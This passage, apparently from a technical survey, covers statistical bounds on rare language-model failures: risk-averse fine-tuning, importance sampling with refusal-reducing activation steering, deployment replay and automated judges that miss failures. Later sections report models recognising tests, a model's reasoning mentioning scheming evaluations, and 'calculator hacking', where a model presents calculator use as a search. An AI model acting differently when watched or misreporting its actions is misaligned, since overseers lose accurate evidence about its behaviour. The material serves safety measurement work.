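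One drawback of giving more weight to high-loss pairs is that some may simply be mislabelled. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats doubt about labels separately, with a chi-squared ball around the probability q that one response is better than the other. The worst case can move q by √(ρ × q × (1 − q)), where ρ sets the size of the ball. With ρ = 0.01, q can fall from 90% to 87%. This protects against unreliable labels on recorded prompts but adds no new prompts.

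### Risk-averse fine-tuning

Work aimed directly at reducing severe outputs mostly uses CVaR. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) generates a batch of responses at each training step. It first trains on whole batches, so that the model also learns from good responses, then gradually narrows to the lowest-reward responses, ending at a chosen share of between 20% and 40% of the batch. It keeps the KL penalty to a reference model.

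The experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. One task was to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, and two others were to continue internet comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the hardest test prompts, with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Risk-averse version |
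|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

The two toxicity gains are large compared with the variation between runs, but the sentiment gain is less certain. Perplexity on positive reviews, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. In a single run with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the score on the hardest film reviews rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

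The "tail" in these results is the set of prompts with the worst scores, which are not especially rare. For film reviews, the tail includes prompts that score −2.5 or less, and more than 1,800 of the 25,000 test prompts score below −2.8. The results also average over the responses to these prompts, so they do not measure how often the model still produces an extreme response.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that accepts the CVaR level as an input, so developers can change the degree of caution without retraining. For each prompt, a small network estimates the reward threshold below which the worst fraction of responses falls, and training puts extra weight on responses below that threshold. They train at levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and test at the levels in between.

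The main experiments use Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, with further tests on models of up to 8 billion. On a safety task covering 19 categories of harm, the worst 20% of responses scored 8.54 on average. On the same measure, separate models trained for the worst 20% scored 8.58, a model trained for the worst 90% scored 5.57, and the original model scored −2.83. Training for more caution than needed reduced scores only slightly on this task. A model trained for the worst 10% averaged 9.14 on the worst 80% of responses, compared with 9.21 for models trained for the worst 80%. The reduction was larger on film reviews, where the corresponding scores were 0.79 and 0.91.

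Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR for each prompt separately and then average over prompts, which can give rare failures no extra weight. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always leads to a loss of 1 and no other prompt ever does. Their measure is then 0.0001 at every CVaR level, the same as the expected loss, because each prompt's loss is certain. CVaR for the worst 10% of all episodes together is ten times as high. Chaudhary and colleagues select the worst responses from the whole batch, which is closer to CVaR over all episodes, but a batch will seldom include the dangerous prompt.

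Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores come mostly from reward models and that nobody has an accepted way to choose the CVaR level. They mention levels of 1% to 10% in energy planning, but the lowest level they train or test is 10%. A lower level would need more responses per prompt, because with 16 responses the CVaR estimate at any level below about 6% depends only on the worst one.

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) treats CVaR and entropic risk as special cases of one training objective for language models. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) applies a mixture of average cost and CVaR while a trained model generates its output, without changing the model.

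The experiments by Xu, Jiang, Chaudhary, Liu and their colleagues show that reweighting can improve performance on hard or unfamiliar cases, but none of them measures failures too rare to appear in the training sample. Reweighting might also make those failures less likely if they have the same cause as the errors it reduces. Testing this would require a separate estimate of very low failure rates before and after training.

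### Choosing between two tested systems

Suppose a developer has tested two finished systems on 1,000 episodes each. System A loses exactly 0.01 every time. System B has shown no loss, but it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 100 in each episode. The expected loss per episode is 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, so A is better. But B has a 61% chance of getting through all 1,000 episodes without a loss. With a = 3, that clean record leads to the following predictions.

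| Predicted loss | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-penalised | 0.01 | 0 |
| Candidate-first | 0.01 | 0 |
| Data-first, if both could lose 100 | 0.310 | 0.300 |
| Data-first, if A cannot lose more than 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.300 |

B has the lowest variance-penalised prediction and the lowest candidate-first prediction, so either rule selects it. Neither record contains any variation, so both margins are zero and both rules make the same choice as comparing averages.

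The data-first objective also selects B if both systems could lose 100. It allows for the same 0.3% chance of an unseen catastrophe in each, which adds about 0.30 to both predictions, so it chooses B because A has a small regular loss. Maurer and Pontil's correction to the variance penalty has the same effect, since it adds 0.70 to both at a = 3. In general, if no candidate has shown a severe loss and all have the same largest possible loss, a valid margin is nearly equal for all of them and hardly affects their order.

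The guarantee still holds here because B's expected loss of 0.05 is below its predicted loss of 0.30. It protects the developer from underestimating a system's expected loss, but the chosen system may still be the worse one.

Knowledge from outside the record can reverse the choice. If A's largest possible loss is below about 97, the data-first prediction is lower for A than for B. The developer might know that A's losses are limited in this way because, for example, A has no access to payments, while B can transfer money. This knowledge has to be about what A can do, because its 1,000 small losses are no evidence of a cap.

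More testing also helps. If each system is tested for 6,000 episodes, B has a 95% chance of failing at least once, which would raise its average loss to 0.017 or more. A would then look better even on the plain average.

### Choosing among many checkpoints

During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and often release the one with the best test results. Suppose there are 100 checkpoints, each with a failure probability just above 0.003 and its own record of 1,000 episodes. Each has a 5% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one has a clean record is 99.4%. The data-first predicted loss at a = 3 for such a checkpoint will be too low.

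The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% equally among the checkpoints, so each has a limit of 0.05% and a rises from 3.0 to 7.6. To keep the predicted loss after a clean record at 0.0030 × L, the developer needs about 2,540 episodes per checkpoint instead of 1,000, about 2.5 times as many. For a failure probability of one in a million, the developer needs 7.6 million clean episodes instead of 3 million. The data needed per checkpoint grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, because a rises only by the logarithm of that number. A thousand checkpoints would need a = 9.9.

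This correction is valid even if the checkpoints share test prompts or behave alike, though it may then be stricter than necessary. If all 100 checkpoints gave identical responses to the same prompts, they would effectively be one system and need no correction.

A developer can use fewer episodes by choosing a checkpoint on one set and then testing only that checkpoint on a fresh set. A clean record over 1,000 new episodes supports the original limit at a = 3, because the developer did not use those episodes to make the choice. With 1,000 selection episodes per checkpoint, the total is 101,000 episodes instead of 254,000. However, the developer must not keep testing other checkpoints until one passes. A plan that allows up to five attempts needs a = 4.6 for each.

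A data-first ball that contains the true distribution covers any number of checkpoints at once, but it needs a larger radius. At a = 3 and T = 1,000, the general bound of Van Parys and colleagues in effect raises a to 16.8 for two possible outcomes and to 141 for twenty. Counting 100 checkpoints raises it to 7.6. Counting needs the smaller radius when there are fewer than (T + 1)^d checkpoints, where d is the number of possible outcomes. At this T, that limit is about a million even for two outcomes.

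The ball is more useful when the candidates form a continuous range, such as every possible threshold for a safety filter, because they are then too numerous to count. Duchi and Namkoong give other bounds for such a range that also hold for all candidates at once, but with a margin that depends on how flexible the set of candidates is. They measure flexibility by how closely the candidates' losses can follow random signs attached to the data. A filter with one adjustable threshold is much less flexible than a large network that can fit almost any data.

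## Measuring rare failures in language models

Researchers can now measure failures that occur in fewer than one in a thousand of a language model's responses. Some of these measurements meet the conditions of the guarantees almost exactly, but only for narrow questions such as how often one model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The conditions are much harder to meet when estimating how often the model will fail in use.

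### Sampling each prompt 10,000 times

Most safety tests sample one or a few responses to each prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 per prompt in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safeguards, and an automated judge scored the responses. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful response. The first column of results uses a single response to each request, generated by always choosing the most likely next token.

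| Model | Single response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

For any one request, the sampled responses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and each is either harmful or not. If the judge labels them correctly, the exact limit for yes/no failures applies. For 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, none of the 10,000 responses was harmful, which gives an upper limit of 0.0003 on the probability of a harmful response at 95% confidence. For the limits to hold for all 313 requests at once, a must be 8.7 instead of 3, which raises this limit to 0.0009.

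### Forecasting from test to deployment

A model that fails on average once in a million queries and answers a million queries a day is expected to fail once a day, and has a 63% chance of failing at least once on a given day. At a billion queries a day, a proven limit of one failure per million queries still allows about 1,000 failures a day.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures from a small test. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the harmful behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if no sampled response is harmful, so it provides the graded score required for extreme value theory. They assume the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability follows a power law in the number of queries, and fit the law to the ten highest values in the test.

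Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Its negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by a third, so the forecast highest probability is about 0.002 for 10,000 queries and 0.017 for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a lognormal distribution.

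An upper estimate at 95% confidence should be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts cannot replace a predicted loss. They also mostly estimate the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little compute, and they cover deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. Reaching billions of queries would take a longer extrapolation that nobody has checked.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with the estimated probability of any harmful response. They predicted the risk of the highest-risk query in a held-out set, and their predictions agreed well with the measured values. This was an easier test because the held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and because the reworded requests were split at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both sets.

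### Importance sampling

Direct sampling is inefficient because almost all the responses it produces are harmless. Importance sampling draws responses from a different model, called the proposal, which fails more often, and corrects for the change by weighting each response. The weight is the response's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimated failure probability is the average of weight × loss, where the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can.

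Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 responses, and the proposal makes every failure exactly 1,000 times as likely. A sample of 500 responses from the original model contains 0.05 failures on average, and 95% of samples that size contain none. A sample of 500 from the proposal contains about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is about 0.0001. Observing 50 failures from the original model would take about 500,000 responses. Importance sampling thus raises the number of observed failures, which determines whether the variance penalty is safe. Fifty is well above the six failures needed at 95% confidence but below the 283 needed at one in a million.

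*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of a KL divergence. For a rare failure, the divergence is from the original model's distribution over failures to the proposal. Sampling from the original model itself therefore takes about 1/p samples, or 10,000 in the example, while the better proposal takes about 10. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives the more precise theorem behind this rule, in which the error also depends on how often the logarithm of the weight is far above its average. If a few failures have very large weights, the rule can underestimate the number of samples needed.

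Angell and colleagues built their proposal distributions by making the model less likely to refuse, which they did by adding a vector to its internal activations. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they also mixed the altered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

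The comparison can only confirm estimates of failure rates high enough to measure with 10,000 direct samples. A measured rate of one in a thousand is based on ten failures, and its 95% interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found no failure. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^(-12), which is far too low to check with 10,000 samples.

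In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probability they could establish in another way. In most of their tests, the "failure" is that a particular token appears in the output. The model's next-token probabilities give the likelihood of this even if the token never appears. The team trained the proposal by adjusting the model's weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.

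For events with probabilities between 10^(-9) and 10^(-7) on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method used on average more than 800 times less compute than direct sampling, including the compute for training the proposal. The reduction was at most 11-fold when the event was three tokens appearing in any order, because the proposal had to cover every ordering. For one fairly common sequence (probability 0.0026), the method used about 60 times as much compute as direct sampling. Harmful behaviour can take many more forms than the orderings of three tokens, so the 800-fold reduction may not apply to it.

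### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with probability one in a million. The proposal makes one of them 100,000 times as likely but leaves the other unchanged. A sample of 1,000 responses contains about 100 failures of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.00001. There is a 99.9% chance that it contains none of the second kind, in which case the estimated total failure probability is about one in a million, half the true value.

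The usual margins do not correct this. At a = 3, the variance-penalised prediction is 1.23 in a million, and the candidate-first prediction is nearly the same, because both are computed from only 100 failures with identical small weights. The data-first objective also depends on the largest possible weighted loss, which is 1 because a failure of the missed kind would have a weight of 1. Its prediction is 0.0030, the same as after 1,000 clean responses from the original model, so importance sampling has improved the estimate of the failures it found without improving the guarantee about the kind it missed.

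Yang and colleagues warn that the standard diagnostic, the effective sample size, can be misleadingly high in such a case because it measures only how much the observed weights vary. Methods that search for dangerous inputs instead of outputs can fail more visibly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest targets, so its estimate is zero.

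Angell and colleagues mix in the original model at each token. This keeps every failure possible, but the maximum weight is too large to be useful. With equal shares of the two models, the weight can double at each token, reaching as much as 2^100 over a 100-token response. The data-first objective would need to use that maximum as its L.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Staged simulation breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate how often a model produces an extremely long or repetitive response. They sample 1,000 prompts and keep the 10% with the most severe responses. They then vary those prompts at random, accepting only changes that keep the response at least as severe, until they again have 1,000. Repeating this produces increasingly severe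 responses, and each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 0.0003. This estimate took 3,700 responses. Sampling the same number directly would be expected to yield only one that reached the target. For GPT-5.4 at its highest tested effort, the estimate was 0.013.

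These probabilities depend on an artificial distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second, "surrogate" model, and changing the surrogate changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60. They describe the results as controlled reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They checked four configurations against direct sampling and make no claim of accuracy for much rarer events.

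The guarantees for independent episodes do not apply to such an estimate, because the prompts in each later stage descend from the same 100 survivors. The method also needs a severity score that increases as responses get closer to the failure. Response length is such a score, but many catastrophes would not have one.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea within a single response. The method uses the model's internal activations to find partial responses that seem more likely to end in failure, and periodically moves the sampling budget towards them. The original model still generates all the text, so the method does not require training a proposal.

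### Replaying real conversations

A test on real traffic comes closest to sampling from the deployment distribution. OpenAI describes one in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. Automated graders count the failures. The accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases.

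GPT-5.4's graded failure rates in production ranged from 322 per 100,000 replies for fabricated facts to 2.2 per 100,000 for remarks about being evaluated. Unsafe responses about self-harm occurred 3.7 times per 100,000. Across the releases, the forecasts differed from the later production rates by a median factor of 1.5.

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Three of the four samples contained about 200,000 conversations, so a failure at that rate would appear about once in each. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For such failures, OpenAI recommends adversarial testing and other targeted methods.

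New kinds of failure are harder to rule out than known ones. If a known kind of failure never appears in 700,000 conversations, the exact 95% upper limit on its rate is about 0.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues can rule out new kinds only at rates above 2.9 per 100,000. They allow for up to ten new kinds at once and assume that their audit finds any kind that appears at least ten times. Their only evidence for that assumption is one fairly common behaviour, which the audit would have found before release.

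### Many responses to few prompts

The 10,000 responses to one request are independent given the request, but they are not 10,000 independent episodes of deployment. Suppose that one request in 1,000 always leads to a harmful response and no other request ever does. A random sample of 313 requests has a 73% chance of containing none of these requests, in which case all 3.13 million responses are harmless. Counting each response as an independent episode then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in a million, although the true rate is one in a thousand.

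A valid calculation treats the share of harmful responses to each request as a single loss between 0 and 1. There are then only 313 independent losses, and if no response is harmful, the upper limit on the average failure rate is 0.0095. Sampling more responses to the same requests cannot lower this limit. A developer who wants to know the average failure rate should therefore sample more requests, with one response to each.

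A small change in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose from about one in ten million to 28%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates these figures somewhat, but sampling responses directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful ones. A limit on the chance of harm for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when another user words the same request differently.

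Failures can also cluster in time. In the GPT-5-series data, typical week-to-week variation under one model was larger than the typical change between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. If a single update causes a run of failures, those failures provide much less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

### Failures that the judge misses

All these measurements rely on a judge, usually another language model, to label failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared the automated checks on a food-ordering agent with a full human review. In one batch, the check that could block a release caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it flagged none of 100 conversations, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The cause was mainly poor design, because the judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations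 in one set but the blocking check did not use those notes.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relationship, which for failures is

flagged rate = p × share of failures flagged + (1 − p) × share of harmless episodes flagged.

Suppose a judge never flags a harmless episode and catches 22% of failures, like the check that caught two of nine problems. If it flags nothing in 10,000 episodes, the 95% upper limit on the flagged rate is 0.0003. The limit on the true failure rate is 0.0003/0.22, or 0.0014, nearly five times as high. With only nine problems, though, the 95% interval for the judge's detection rate runs from 6% to 55%, and at the lower end the limit on the failure rate is 0.0048. A strict 95% guarantee would also have to divide the allowed 5% chance of error between the estimates of the flagged rate and the detection rate.

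If the judge might miss every failure, a record with no flagged failures puts no upper limit on the true failure rate. The batch in which the check missed all 23 defects leaves that possibility open. All three objectives treat the judge's labels as correct, so none of them accounts for missed failures. Even the data-first objective predicts a failure rate of only 0.0003 after 10,000 unflagged episodes.

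False alarms can far outnumber real failures. If one episode in a million is a real failure, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless episode in 1,000 raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the acceptable failure rate using the judge's error rates, estimated from a small set of human labels, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a corrected estimate with a confidence interval. At this failure rate, either correction would require estimating the false-alarm rate to within less than one in a million. Having people review every flagged episode is simpler, and removes the false alarms they recognise, but it does not recover failures the judge missed.

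Human reviewers miss failures too. Two people independently labelled the same 80 conversations from the ordering agent. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9, and 8 conversations were marked by both.

### Tests that the model recognises

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results come from a different distribution than its behaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether recorded sessions came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of sessions in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In a set of tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 27% of cases, compared with 0.02% in real use.

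A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but if it does, the guarantee can be much weaker. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of test episodes. Of three million episodes without a failure, only 30,000 then provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate in use rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the episodes set no limit on that rate.

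Replaying conversations reduces this problem, but agents that use tools are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that change. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools for its coding agents. When the simulating model had access to the original files and earlier tool responses, a model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one did no better than chance.

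### Choosing a radius for distribution shift

A KL or variance margin based on a/T covers only the error that arises when T independent, correctly labelled episodes from the right distribution happen to look too safe. This error shrinks as T grows, and so does the margin, but running more episodes does not reduce the errors caused by unrepresentative prompts, missed failures or models recognising that they are being tested.

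The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replayed conversations gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate in actual use was 35.2. The replayed rate corresponds to about three failures in 200,000 replies. From that record, the data-first objective predicts about 5 per 100,000 at a = 3 and about 11 per 100,000 at a = 13.8, which sets the margin for one-in-a-million confidence. Even the higher prediction is less than a third of the rate in actual use.

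To include the true rate, a data-first ball would need a radius of about 0.00028, almost 20 times the 0.000015 needed to cover sampling error at a = 3. This radius would have to stay fixed as the record grows, because more replays of the same kind would repeat the same error. The predicted failure rate would then be at least 28 per 100,000 after a clean record of any length.

Evidence for a shift radius has to come from comparing tests with deployment, such as by measuring the forecasting errors from earlier releases. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one. Changes in the conversations would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold, so fixing the replay system would justify a smaller radius. But past errors are a poor guide when a new model has new tools or attracts new uses, and they warn against treating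 their results as evidence about such changes.

A KL radius also does little to limit very rare failures. A radius of 0.00028 allows a one-in-a-billion failure to become about 280,000 times as likely. A direct limit on the ratio of deployment frequency to test frequency is easier to interpret. If no kind of episode is more than 20 times as common in deployment as in the test, the expected loss in deployment is at most 20 times that in the test. Three million test episodes without a failure would then support an upper limit of 20 in a million on the deployment failure rate, at 95% confidence. The developer would still have to justify the factor of 20, which the error for calculator hacking slightly exceeded.
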